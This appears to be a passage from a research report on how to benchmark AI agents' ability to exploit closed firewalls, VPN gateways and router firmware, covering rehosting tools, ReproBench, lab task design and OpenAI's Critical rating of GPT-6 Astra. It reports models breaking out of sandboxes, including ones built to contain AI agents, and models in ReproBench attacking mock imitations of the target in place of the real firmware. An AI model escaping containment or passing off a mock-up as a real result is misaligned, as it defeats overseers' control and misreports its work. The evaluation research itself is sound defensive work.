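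Appliance vendors generally don't publish symbols for their own code or give customers anything as convenient as the Windows kernel debugger, so a DeepBinary score probably overstates how well an agent would do on an appliance. When Kim and colleagues removed the decompiler and related tools but kept the debugger, GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws than with the usual setup. An agent facing an appliance could still use a decompiler if it could obtain readable firmware, but it would often have to work without the debugger.

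The difference between a crash and an exploit is at least as important. On CyberBinGym, Codex scored 88% for crashes but 20% for exploits, and Kimi Code scored 64% and zero. DeepBinary has no exploit score, so its defect count is more comparable to the crash scores than to the exploit scores.

These results will also become outdated quickly. None of the three papers gives a score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model.

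### Flaws that don't cause a crash

Many of the flaws that attackers exploit in appliances, such as command injections and authentication bypasses, aren't memory errors. In a command injection, the program inserts a user's input into an operating system command, and part of the input runs as a separate command. An authentication bypass gives an attacker access that should require logging in. The software may keep running normally during either attack, so an oracle that only checks for crashes can miss it.

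None of the three benchmarks covers these flaws. Wijayadi and colleagues include only memory errors, Kim and colleagues require a kernel crash, and SRE-Bench doesn't test exploitation at all. Crash-based tests are still relevant to some appliance attacks, since the Ivanti VPN flaw CVE-2025-0282 is a buffer overflow. But if half of the exploited flaws in a set of firewalls were injections and bypasses, such tests would be useless for at least half of the tasks.

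A benchmark author can detect these attacks without source code by checking what the attacker achieved, as CVE-Bench does. For example, the author can store a secret in a setting that only an administrator can read, or watch an address that the appliance has no reason to contact. Repeating the attack on the fixed release also works for any type of flaw, and it catches an agent that got in with a default password.

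A secret alone isn't enough to confirm an exploit, because an appliance's legitimate features can look like one. For instance, many firewalls let an administrator send test traffic to any address. Wijayadi and colleagues handle this problem by reading the logs, and a firewall benchmark would probably need to do the same.

It is hard to predict whether agents would do better or worse on these flaws than on CyberBinGym. Most CyberBinGym failures happened after the agent had found a crash, when it had to turn memory corruption into control of the program. A command injection largely removes that step, because the attacker's command runs as soon as the attack works. But an agent can tell from a crash that it is making progress, while a near miss on a login check may look like any other refused request. For known vulnerabilities, where the agent can compare two releases to find the changed check,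 I think skipping the extra step is likely to matter more than losing that feedback. If so, the 20% exploitation rate understates the risk to appliances.

CVE-Bench somewhat supports this view, since some of its flaws are missing permission checks and its agents don't receive the source. Claude Opus 4.8's 65% score on CVE-Bench may be a better guide to how it would do against a firewall's management page than its score on any of the binary benchmarks. The main weakness of this comparison is that the models may know the CVE-Bench applications from their public source code.

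Each binary benchmark approximates one part of the job reasonably well. CyberBinGym suits memory flaws in the open-source components that vendors build into their firmware, especially if the author compiles those components with the vendor's protections. SRE-Bench is better for testing whether an agent can understand a vendor's own unfamiliar code. DeepBinary is the only one of the three with real proprietary targets, and its method of repeating runs on fresh virtual machines would transfer well to an appliance that the vendor supplies as a virtual machine.

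Benchmark developers could fill part of the gap without any vendor's permission. They could compile open-source router or VPN software with known injection and bypass flaws, leave out the symbols, and score agents on whether they recover planted secrets. The agents' training data might still include the programs, and many of the programs would run on an ordinary processor instead of the appliance's own hardware. But the tasks would cover injection and bypass flaws, which crash-based benchmarks leave out.

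## Firmware that depends on its hardware

AI agents can look for flaws in a router's firmware without running it. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that searched the files of real firmware images and found 1,802 vulnerabilities with a precision of 71%, so roughly three in ten of their reports were false alarms. An exploitation benchmark needs stronger evidence, from attacks on a running service. Class D products exist only as firmware for their own hardware, so running the service requires either the device or an emulator.

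### Why firmware doesn't start on a server

The processor is the most obvious difference between a router and a server, and the easiest to deal with. Most router firmware contains machine code for MIPS or ARM processors, which an x86 server can't execute directly. An emulator such as QEMU, which most research in this area uses, translates the instructions as it runs them, but it doesn't supply the rest of the router's hardware.

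Vendors usually build the kernel for particular chips and include drivers for them. An emulator lacks those chips, so the kernel may crash before it starts any programs. *Towards Automated Dynamic Analysis for Linux-based Embedded Firmware* (Chen, Egele and colleagues, 2016) lists fixed hardware peripherals, the processors and the lack of a direct interface into the firmware as main difficulties.

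A router also stores settings such as its network address, its region and which services to start in non-volatile memory (NVRAM). Some of these settings exist only on the device, not in the firmware file that customers download. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes an ASUS router whose web server became reachable only after the paper's system had reconstructed 198 settings.

Some programs check for a piece of hardware and quit or hang if it is absent. *FIRMCURE* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in two Tenda routers, where it stopped the web service from starting. Services also wait for one another. In a TP-Link camera from the same study, start-up looped endlessly because a file that marks the storage as ready never appeared.

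These problems often come in sequence, and each one shows up only after the previous one is fixed. A D-Link router in the study couldn't boot because a library was missing. With the library in place, its web server had no valid configuration file. The server then needed a network protocol that the emulator didn't support, and after that it exceeded a limit on open files.

### How rehosting works

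Rehosting has four steps:

1. Unpack the firmware image to get the device's file system. Encryption or an unknown file format can end the attempt here.
2. Emulate either one service or the whole system.
3. Supply the missing parts, such as settings, files and network interfaces.
4. Send requests to the service and check that the vendor's own program answers them.

User-mode emulation runs a single program, translating its instructions but passing its requests for files and network access to the host's kernel. System-mode emulation simulates a whole machine, which boots a kernel and then starts the firmware's programs in their usual order.

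User mode is simpler and faster, but the program may lack the other services it normally communicates with. *FIRM-AFL*, a firmware fuzzer, combines the two modes and averaged 8.2 times the throughput of system-mode fuzzing. Throughput matters less for a benchmark, since an AI agent sends far fewer requests than a fuzzer.

Even in system mode, researchers often don't run the vendor's kernel. In one strategy that Hong and colleagues describe, researchers replace it with a closely matching ready-made kernel and keep the vendor's programs. This avoids most driver problems, but it also removes any flaw in the vendor's kernel. A benchmark author therefore couldn't use this approach for a kernel flaw such as Juniper's CVE-2025-21590.

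### Firmadyne and FirmAE

Chen and colleagues built Firmadyne, which they describe as the first system to emulate whole Linux-based firmware images, and tested it on about 9,500 of them. *FirmAE* (2020) later reported that Firmadyne could run only 183 of 1,124 (16.28%) router and camera images from eight leading manufacturers. The main cause of failure was that the emulated environment differed from the real one.

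FirmAE's developers put less effort into imitating the hardware. Their system applies simple fixes at set points during start-up to get the services running, even if the result is not a faithful copy of the device. Hong and colleagues report that the fixes fall into five groups, based on common failures in 437 images. Ecosyste.ms' *FirmAE*, a copy of the project's own description, gives a success rate of 79.36% on the same 1,124 images.

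That figure is a poor guide to other firmware. Shen and colleagues ran FirmAE on 1,122 images from its public test set and 10,033 images from LFwC, a larger public collection of Linux firmware. A web service responded for 79.4% of the first set and 25.5% of the second. For D-Link products, the rate fell from 88.2% to 6.8%. Shen and colleagues note that FirmAE's test set closely matches its built-in templates, whereas many LFwC products follow other conventions. A benchmark author who picks a router flaw without regard to FirmAE's strengths should expect a success rate closer to the overall LFwC rate.

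### AI-assisted rehosting

Fixed rules can't cover every vendor's habits, but language models are fairly good at diagnosing failures from start-up logs. Two systems published in 2026 use them for this.

FirmPilot, by Shen and colleagues, divides the work among several agents. One searches the web for information about the device, and another plans the order of repairs. Three more propose changes to the files, the stored settings and the network configuration. The agents can make only certain kinds of changes, and the system restarts the firmware after each round to check whether they helped. Each image gets up to three rounds and 40 minutes.

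FirmCure, by Hong and colleagues, first works out which programs the web service needs and which exist only to manage absent hardware. It then prepares a start-up script without the hardware programs, repairs boot failures one at a time, and sends any remaining faults to specialist agents. It spends up to 45 minutes on each image.

| Test set | Images | What counts as success | Earlier system | Later system |
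|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirmAE's original set | 1,124 | The firmware runs | Firmadyne: 16.3% | FirmAE: 79.4% |
| FirmAE's public set | 1,122 | A web service answers | FirmAE: 79.4% | FirmPilot: 82.2% |
| LFwC | 10,033 | A web service answers | FirmAE: 25.5% | FirmPilot: 52.4% |
| FirmCure's selection | 21 | The web service handles logins, settings and similar requests | FirmAE: 9.5% | FirmCure: 90.5% |

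FirmPilot's 52.4% and FirmCure's 90.5% are not comparable. FirmPilot passes if the firmware returns a login page or even a redirect. FirmCure had to meet a stricter test, but on only 21 images, which Hong and colleagues chose for variety. Two other recent systems, Greenhouse and Firmwell, succeeded on 9.5% and 19.0% of the same 21 images. The ranking is probably right, but 90.5% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate for router firmware in general.

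The LFwC result is more useful for estimating how much firmware can be emulated. Of the 4,777 images that FirmPilot couldn't get to respond, 2,604 failed during emulation, 1,675 during unpacking or registration, and 498 because of problems handling the processor architecture. Another 880 entries in the collection were not tested because their download links no longer worked.

Shen and colleagues also replaced one agent at a time with fixed rules. Of the 5,256 successful images, 2,003 stopped responding when the agent for stored settings was replaced, and 2,472 stopped when the planning agent was replaced. For 1,484 images, replacing either the settings agent or the network agent alone caused a failure, which supports the view that these problems are entangled.

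Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, did much worse. It got a web service to respond for 545 LFwC images (5.4%) and used about 291 times as many tokens per image as FirmPilot, though it succeeded on 231 images where FirmPilot failed. Shen and colleagues state that all the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the comparison measures the value of FirmPilot's specialised tools more than the limits of the strongest models.

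In FirmCure's test, six of the 21 images worked as soon as the system had removed the hardware programs. The others needed repairs during boot or afterwards. Hong and colleagues measured the cost for six images and found an average of about $2.18, with the work taking between 13 and 27 minutes. Such repairs often take an expert hours, which costs far more.

The two failures were the Xiaomi AX9000 and the Netgear XR500, which Hong and colleagues describe as newer and more complex. Both opened a network port, but the Xiaomi's web server crashed when it handled requests, because several proprietary programs depended on one another in ways the agents couldn't work out. On the Netgear, the service that carries messages between programs never started. The agents spent most of their time on plausible repairs that didn't work.

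Hong and colleagues used the rehosted firmware to reproduce ten known vulnerabilities in three devices and find five new ones in a fourth. These results show that rehosted firmware can serve as a target, but they don't show that an AI agent can attack it unaided, because the researchers confirmed the new flaws by hand.

### ReproBench

ReproBench (He et al.) tests whether AI models can go from a CVE number to a working attack on the real firmware. It covers 30 flaws chosen from 696 candidates: ten buffer overflows, ten command injections and ten authentication bypasses. To qualify, a flaw needed enough public information to support scoring, and its firmware had to still be publicly available. The paper doesn't state how many of the harder cases the firmware requirement removed.

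Five models each attempted every flaw three times, for a total of 450 runs. Each run used a fresh container on an ARM server. The models had to write a plan, worth 20% of the overall score, and then carry it out. He and colleagues scored the work in six phases. The first four, worth 15 points each, were gathering information, obtaining the firmware, unpacking it and identifying the vulnerable program. The last two, worth 20 points each, were getting the real service to run and triggering the flaw.

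| Model | Average overall score, out of 100 | Flaws with the service running, out of 30 | Flaws triggered, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 7 | 5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.6 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns count flaws for which a model earned at least 15 of the 20 points in that phase. Models triggered the flaw in real vendor code in 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw (5.3%). They averaged 3.7 points out of 20 for getting the service to run and 2.8 for triggering the flaw. These figures use each model's best result from three attempts, so a typical attempt went worse.

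The eight successful combinations include 16 successful runs but cover only five flaws. In six runs, the models attacked a Xiaomi router whose processor architecture matched the server's, so they could run the vendor's program without emulating a processor. Another six runs used MikroTik's virtual edition. Only the remaining four, all by GLM-5.2, ran a D-Link or Tenda web service in user-mode emulation. These four runs contradict the conclusion by He and colleagues that success is possible only on devices with the same architecture as the server.

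In the most common failure, described at the start, the model attacked its own imitation of the device (204 runs, 45.3%). In 93 runs, it found the right program but couldn't get it working, and in 75 it failed to obtain the right firmware. Unpacking failed in another 36.

Many models gave up before meeting a technical obstacle. The firmware for one Xiaomi flaw was available on the company's public download server, but only one of 15 runs looked for it there. The other 14 treated it as unavailable and wrote a mock server in Python. Half of the command-injection runs made no progress after gathering information. He et al. suggest that models didn't pursue the real program because a short script is enough to demonstrate command injection. By contrast, 73% of runs obtained the firmware for buffer overflows, which depend on how the real program arranges its memory.

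Persistence probably explains much of the difference between models. GLM-5.2 worked for 25 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for four. A prompt that required real firmware, or an agent that automatically rejected mock-ups, might therefore raise scores with the same models. The test also left out stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did very well on the simulated firmware in SRE-Bench.

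The failure counts are approximate. He et al. attribute 15 failures to infrastructure problems, but elsewhere report that 81 runs failed for such reasons and left no session record. GPT-5.5 accounts for 35 of the 81, over a third of its 90 runs, so technical faults may partly explain its low score.

Models in ReproBench have to prepare their own target, so the benchmark measures something different from skill at attacking firmware. Success also depends on the exact goal. FirmCure couldn't get the Xiaomi AX9000's web interface to work, yet three models in ReproBench triggered a flaw in another of the router's services, which they could run separately. An author who needs only one vulnerable service can ignore many of the faults that stop the rest of the device.

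A benchmark author could use systems such as FirmPilot and FirmCure to build a fairly large set of class D tasks, mostly from home routers, so the low rehosting scores in ReproBench are a weak reason to leave out firmware altogether. The author would still need a known flaw in each image, a reference exploit and permission to use the firmware.

### Fidelity

A rehosted service runs the vendor's code in a different environment from the device's, so an exploit may work in one and fail in the other. Memory-corruption exploits are especially sensitive to these differences. If the device places data at random addresses and the emulator doesn't, an attack may succeed only in the emulator. A replacement library can also shift the program's memory and break an attack that works on the real router. The effect can be large. In CyberBinGym, standard protections stopped most of Codex's exploits.

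An emulated processor is usually slower than the host, and the difference in timing may make an exploit that needs two operations to overlap easier or harder to carry out.

Emulators often leave out neighbouring processes deliberately. FirmCure, for example, omits watchdog timers, which restart a device when its software hangs. On a real router, an attack that crashes the web server might cause a restart and give the attacker another chance. In the emulator, the service may stay down, and the benchmark would record a failure.

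Reconstructed settings are a less obvious risk. FirmPilot supplied about 479,000 settings across 1,971 images, including nearly 12,000 related to authentication and access. It takes values from the firmware's own files where it can and rejects some suspicious ones, but a wrong guess could still turn a login check on or off. Shen and colleagues tested the rehosted devices with public exploit modules and confirmed 193 findings by hand, of which 163 concerned exposed authentication. Some of these findings, though valid for the rehosted firmware, might not hold for a physical router.

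Researchers have measured fidelity in two main ways. *What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (2022) compares the sequence of code blocks that runs in the emulator with the sequence on the real device. It counts the blocks that the emulator adds, misses or replaces, and sums the differences for three parts of the program's execution:

D_emulator = D_init + D_main + D_irq

Here D_init covers initialisation, D_main covers the main program, and D_irq covers the handling of interrupts, which are signals from hardware. The result becomes a score from 0 to 1. Two runs on the same device with the same input can differ, so the measure must not count normal variation as an error.

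*Firmware Re-hosting Through Static Binary-level Porting* (2021) uses a narrower test that suits a benchmark better. A vulnerability must trigger in the emulator as it does on the device. The test compares only the vulnerable function's path through the code and the contents of the stack, the memory area that holds a function's local data. According to the paper, this data is difficult to collect from a real device, such as an industrial controller.

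Both methods need the device that rehosting is supposed to replace. But a laboratory could buy one router, run the reference exploit on it, and repeat the test in the emulator with the vulnerable and the fixed firmware. If the results match, it can use emulated copies for the many attempts a benchmark requires. A model might still find a different attack that works only in the emulator, so the laboratory should repeat surprising successes on the router.

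Command injections and authentication bypasses are safer choices for rehosted tasks than buffer overflows because they depend less on memory layout. Their results depend more on the settings, which a tester can compare with the device's management page.

### Home routers and enterprise appliances

Nearly all of this research concerns equipment for homes and small offices. Of the 30 flaws in ReproBench, 22 are in routers and only one is in a firewall. LFwC consists largely of images from brands such as Netgear, D-Link, ASUS and TP-Link. FirmCure supports only ARM and MIPS processors, and Hong and colleagues tested it on home routers, cameras and similar devices. Among its 21 images, the closest to an enterprise appliance is probably DrayTek's Vigor3900, a router sold to businesses. FirmCure got the router's web service working, but the three systems it was compared with failed at every stage.

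These products are closer to a botnet operator's targets than to the corporate gateways that espionage and ransomware groups prefer.

Many enterprise appliances run on ordinary PC processors or have a virtual edition that does. An x86 server can run such software without translating its instructions, which removes one of the obstacles that held back the models in ReproBench. FirmPilot offers little direct evidence about these appliances, because about 90% of its successes came from firmware for the MIPS and ARM processors common in routers, and Shen and colleagues group x86 with several rarer types.

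Even with a familiar processor, an enterprise firewall may have a modified kernel, look for particular hardware and run many proprietary services that depend on one another. The AX9000 failed because of such services, even though FirmCure could emulate its processor. The AX9000 may therefore be a better guide to how hard firewalls are to emulate than a simpler router that needs one missing file.

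A vendor that sells a virtual edition has already solved most of these problems. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each triggered the MikroTik flaw in all three attempts after booting the company's virtual edition. GPT-5.5 triggered no other flaw in the benchmark.

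## Virtual machines and private test laboratories

Like MikroTik, most big firewall and VPN vendors sell their operating systems as virtual machines, because customers who rent cloud servers can't install a physical appliance there. Any laboratory with a licence can therefore run these products on an ordinary server, so the claim that benchmarks can't reproduce them is wrong for most of the well-known brands.

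### Official virtual editions

| Vendor | Hardware product | Virtual edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fortinet | FortiGate firewalls | FortiGate-VM |
| Palo Alto Networks | PA-Series firewalls | VM-Series |
| Cisco | ASA and Firepower firewalls | ASAv and FTDv |
| Check Point | Quantum firewalls | CloudGuard |
| Juniper | SRX firewalls | vSRX |
| F5 | BIG-IP gateways | BIG-IP Virtual Edition |
| Citrix | NetScaler gateways | NetScaler VPX |
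| Ivanti | Connect Secure VPN gateways | Connect Secure virtual appliance |
| SonicWall | TZ and NSa firewalls | NSv |

The table includes all four vendors whose edge devices VulnCheck linked to ransomware campaigns. A tester still has to confirm that the affected product and release have a virtual edition and that this edition contains the flaw. Class B business platforms such as SharePoint don't need a special virtual edition.

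Fortinet's *FortiOS 8.0 KVM Administration Guide* describes FortiGate-VM as having all the security and networking services common to the hardware firewalls. Fortinet's *FortiOS 8.0 VMware ESXi Administration Guide* repeats this for virtual machines running on ESXi. The description comes from the vendor, but it is believable because the virtual and hardware firewalls both run FortiOS. The virtual edition is probably a good substitute for the hardware when testing a flaw in a login page or a VPN service.

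Virtual editions differ from physical devices mostly in the layers close to the hardware. Many physical FortiGates have special chips that speed up encryption and traffic inspection. The virtual edition does this work in software, so it may not have the flaws in those chips' drivers. Some small-office firewalls have ARM processors, while virtual editions usually run on x86, and a memory-corruption exploit written for one will normally fail on the other. A virtual machine also lacks the physical device's start-up protections, so it is a poor target for testing whether an attacker can keep control through a restart.

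Trial licences cause larger differences. In an older release, Fortinet's *FortiGate-VM evaluation license* limits the trial to 15 days, one processor, 2 GB of memory and weak encryption, with no HTTPS access to the management page. A deployed firewall would almost certainly have HTTPS enabled, so a benchmark built on the trial edition could omit the service that attackers target.

### What a virtual-machine task needs

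Many laboratories rent cloud servers, which are already virtual machines. To run an appliance there, they need nested virtualization, meaning one virtual machine inside another. Ubuntu's *How to enable nested virtualisation* shows that the owner of an Intel or AMD host can switch this on with a small settings change. A cloud customer doesn't control the host, so they must choose a server type that supports it or rent a physical machine.

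The appliance must also be in a format that the hypervisor accepts. Fortinet's *KVM Administration Guide* lists separate formats for different hypervisors. Some vendors don't offer this choice, but their images can often be converted. *Steps to run Ootbi virtual appliance on Proxmox VE*, a guide for users of a backup appliance, explains how to unpack the vendor's VMware image and convert its disk for Proxmox, a free platform for running virtual machines.

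Memory limits the number of attempts that can run at once. Fortinet gives 2 GB as the minimum for FortiGate-VM, and a realistic task also needs machines for the agent and for whatever the firewall protects. If each attempt takes 8 GB in total, a server with 128 GB can run about 15 at once.

Restoring a virtual machine snapshot that includes memory shortens resets because the appliance resumes in a working state, without the few minutes of booting. VirtRigaud's *Proxmox VE Provider* describes software that restores such snapshots and clones virtual machines.

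Every copy restored from one memory snapshot has the same randomised memory addresses, so ten attempts all test the same layout. Booting from a clean disk each time is slower but better for testing memory-corruption flaws. The memory snapshot should be fine for testing a missing permission check.

The appliance must also stay activated after each reset. According to Fortinet's *Evaluation licenses*, the trial period starts at the first boot, and attempting to upgrade the firmware locks the graphical interface until the customer uploads a full licence. A tester who needs both the vulnerable and the fixed release therefore needs a full licence. The tester should activate the appliance before taking the snapshot and correct the clock after each restore so that the licence expires on the right date.

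The oracle usually can't run inside the appliance, because the owner gets no administrator shell on its operating system. When the appliance is a firewall, the tester can instead put a secret on a server in the network it protects. If an agent with no account retrieves that secret, the tester knows the firewall has failed without having to look inside it.

Much of the supporting software is free. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, maintains the testing framework Inspect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes add-ons for running tests in containers and in Proxmox virtual machines. Inspect runs outside the test environment and sends the agent's commands into it. UK AISI has helped its US counterpart CAISI and the research groups METR and Apollo Research adopt these tools.

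### A worked example

Suppose the target is a VPN gateway with a known authentication bypass that the vendor has since fixed. A laboratory could turn the flaw into a task as follows.

1. The laboratory gets the vulnerable and the fixed image, along with written permission to run the tests and publish the results. It records a hash of each file.
2. It builds an isolated network of three virtual machines. The agent works on one, the gateway runs on another, and the last is an internal server that only the gateway can reach.
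3. It sets up the gateway through the management page, as a customer would. It replaces the default passwords and creates one ordinary VPN user, whose password the agent doesn't get.
4. It activates the gateway and saves a snapshot.
5. Before each attempt, a script restores all three machines and puts a new random secret on the internal server. The script then logs in as the ordinary user to confirm that the gateway works, and ends that session.
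6. The agent gets the gateway's address, its version number, the public description of the flaw and two hours. It passes if it submits the secret.
7. After a success, the laboratory repeats the attack on the fixed release, and a reviewer reads the log.

The login in step 5 separates technical faults from failures by the agent. If the ordinary user can't log in, the script discards the attempt and starts again. If the attack still works on the fixed release in step 7, the agent has either found a new flaw, which the laboratory should report to the vendor, or exploited a mistake in the setup.

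The task also needs a reference exploit that works on the vulnerable release and fails on the fixed one. UK AISI encourages this kind of check in Inspect Cyber, its package for hacking tests. Each test has one file that describes it and another that describes the machines it needs. A laboratory could publish both without the vendor's image.

The cost figures below are the author's own estimates, not published prices.

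| Work on the first task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Arrange licences and permission | 10–40 |
| Get both releases and build the network | 8–16 |
| Configure and activate the gateway | 8–24 |
| Write or adapt a reference exploit | 16–80 |
| Build and test the oracle and the resets | 16–40 |
| Total | 58–200 |

At $100 an hour, the work would cost $5,800 to $20,000. The estimate for the reference exploit has the widest range because only some flaws have a public exploit to start from. A second flaw in the same product might take half as long, since the network, the oracle and the reset script would already exist.

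Four licensed copies at an assumed $1,000 to $5,000 each would add $4,000 to $20,000 a year. Thirty two-hour attempts, with ten minutes for each reset, take 65 hours of machine time, or a little over 17 hours when split across four copies. The 65 hours would cost about $33 at an assumed 50 cents an hour for a suitable cloud server. The AI model would cost more than the server, between $450 and $1,150 for 30 attempts, based on the $15 to $38 per task that agents cost in CyberBinGym.

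The first year would therefore cost roughly $10,000 to $41,000, mostly for people and licences. Twenty such tasks would take 1,160 to 4,000 hours, even if no setup were reused. Spence and colleagues spent more than 5,000 hours on SRE-Bench, so an appliance benchmark of useful size would take less work than researchers have already put into another project. Getting the vendors' permission is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the money.

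### FrontierCyber and physical devices

If a product has no virtual edition, a laboratory can still attack the device itself. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, does this in a private benchmark. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes racks of devices with repeatable resets and controlled network connections. The benchmark also includes browsers, databases and other software.

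Each challenge fixes the target, the agent's starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file or running code on the device. The agent has to work out how to reach the goal itself. Irregular doesn't plant flaws, but some challenges use old versions with known flaws, and it marks these as a separate kind of test. The oracle is a hidden value that becomes readable only when the agent reaches the goal.

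Irregular also records partial progress. In one of its methods, it installs a uniquely named app on a phone and asks the agent to attack the phone through the browser, which has no legitimate way to list installed apps. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past a protection, even if it never reaches the goal. This method would suit firewalls well, with an oddly named user account in place of the app.

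Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges, which Irregular sorted by expected difficulty before the test.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra is clearly the stronger model. The difficulty ratings are less convincing, because both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Irregular accepts that individual predictions can be wrong and revises them after seeing how models perform. The score of zero on the Elite challenges is also weak evidence, since there were only seven of them. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about one time in five.

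The targets also change over time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used an earlier set, on which the same Sol model solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%). The later 15% doesn't mean that Sol improved. Irregular advises against comparing scores from different sets, or even from the same set in different months, because flaws may become public in between.

Irregular lists phones, routers, browsers, databases and software libraries as target types for FrontierCyber. The seven software products it names, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg, all have public source code. It doesn't name a firewall or a VPN gateway, and it lists embedded systems among its future plans. Astra averaged 100% in the network attack category of a separate Irregular test suite. That category includes firewalls, but Irregular doesn't specify whether they are commercial products. FrontierCyber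 covers closed phones, which matter for spyware, but its published description gives little reason to think that it covers the corporate gateways that espionage and ransomware groups attack.

A test on closed devices doesn't have to keep its targets secret. The hacking contest Pwn2Own announces its targets before the event, though the organisers don't hand out the vendors' software. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists seven categories of target, starting with phones, and limits the contest to 80 entries. An AI benchmark that announced its targets in advance would let developers train for them, but it could publish the list after the test.

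### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used FrontierCyber as part of its evidence when it rated Astra's hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

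In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used four public benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro (flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox) and SRE-Bench. It dropped CVE-Bench because models had saturated it.

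Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that old flaws in its training data had inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 Chrome flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did much better than Sol. This is a good argument for private or very recent tasks, since the public score alone could not show whether Astra's result depended on flaws it had seen in training.

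Another internal benchmark, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its own agents. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra long assignments against a browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents. It broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full privileges within 12 hours.

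Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI supplied source code and web access and allowed more than 40 hours for the browser, while Irregular tested without public internet access. The difference shows how much the result of an expert-led test depends on what the experts provide.

The Critical rating is weaker evidence about firewalls than its name suggests. Private tests don't necessarily include proprietary products, and OpenAI gave Astra source code in its expert-led tests and in Sandbox Bench. ExploitBench and ExploitGym also supply source code, while SRE-Bench withholds it but doesn't test exploitation. Astra's skills probably carry over largely to closed appliances, but most of OpenAI's evidence comes from targets whose code the model could read.

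Some of the published evidence on Anthropic's models comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports better results on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden secret, and a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI can compare rival companies' models this way, which is harder for a company that keeps its benchmark private. Results on puzzles and simulated networks are weak evidence of how a model would perform against any particular commercial firewall.

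### What outsiders can check

A private suite can include licensed products without giving anyone a copy, and its tasks are less likely to end up in training data. The second advantage weakens over time, because a tester who finds a new flaw should report it, and the vendor's fix then makes the flaw public.

Outsiders have to trust the tester because they can't repeat the test, look for faulty tasks or check which products are in it. Chen found serious faults in published reproductions by running them again, which nobody outside Irregular or OpenAI can do with their private tasks. Irregular also has commercial ties to the companies it assesses, and says its testing platform already helps several leading AI laboratories. Those ties make outside checks more valuable, but they are no reason to dismiss Irregular's results, some of which are unflattering to the models.

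The total score shows almost nothing about the mix of targets. If 10 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges were corporate gateways, a model that went from solving none of them to solving all ten would gain only 4.4 percentage points overall, and readers could not tell from the total score where the gain came from.

Irregular could fix most of this without revealing any vulnerabilities by publishing the number of challenges and the success rate for each type of product, and stating how many challenges had source code available. A category with only two or three challenges might reveal too much, so Irregular could merge the smallest categories. Vendors that forbid published tests of named products may also object less to results for a whole category.

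### Vendor and government laboratories

A vendor could remove several of these obstacles. It has every old release, and it can issue licences that work offline and permit publication. It also has the source code, so it could compile a vulnerable release with a sanitizer. In return, it would learn how well AI models attack its products before criminals do.

The vendor could pick flaws that models are bad at exploiting, or block publication of an embarrassing result. The laboratory should therefore choose the flaws by a fixed rule, such as including every flaw in the vendor's products that entered the KEV catalogue in a given year. The vendor should agree to publication before anyone runs a model.

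A government laboratory is probably the better host for a benchmark that covers several vendors. Competing firewall companies have little reason to trust one another with old images, and an AI company that runs the tests has an interest in the score. UK AISI already tests models from different companies and has the virtual-machine tools. It could hold the licensed images and run outside researchers' agents on request, as Spence and colleagues do for SRE-Bench, though it would need separate agreements with the vendors.

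A government institute with ties to intelligence agencies may prefer not to publish which products AI models can break into, and researchers in other countries would still have to trust the results it reported. CAISI could help as a second host because it already uses some of the same tools. The two institutes could run identical task files on images with matching hashes and publish both sets of results. If the scores differed widely, outsiders would at least know that one of the tests was faulty.

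## What AI models have done against proprietary products

Irregular names no firewall or VPN gateway among its FrontierCyber targets, and the public benchmarks contain almost none. Direct evidence on such products therefore comes from security companies, a researcher who found a flaw in one with a model's help, and Google's observations of attackers. On this evidence, AI models can attack closed products. The lack of source code seems to hinder them much more in finding new flaws than in reproducing flaws the vendor has already fixed.

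### Fortinet's tests of its own products

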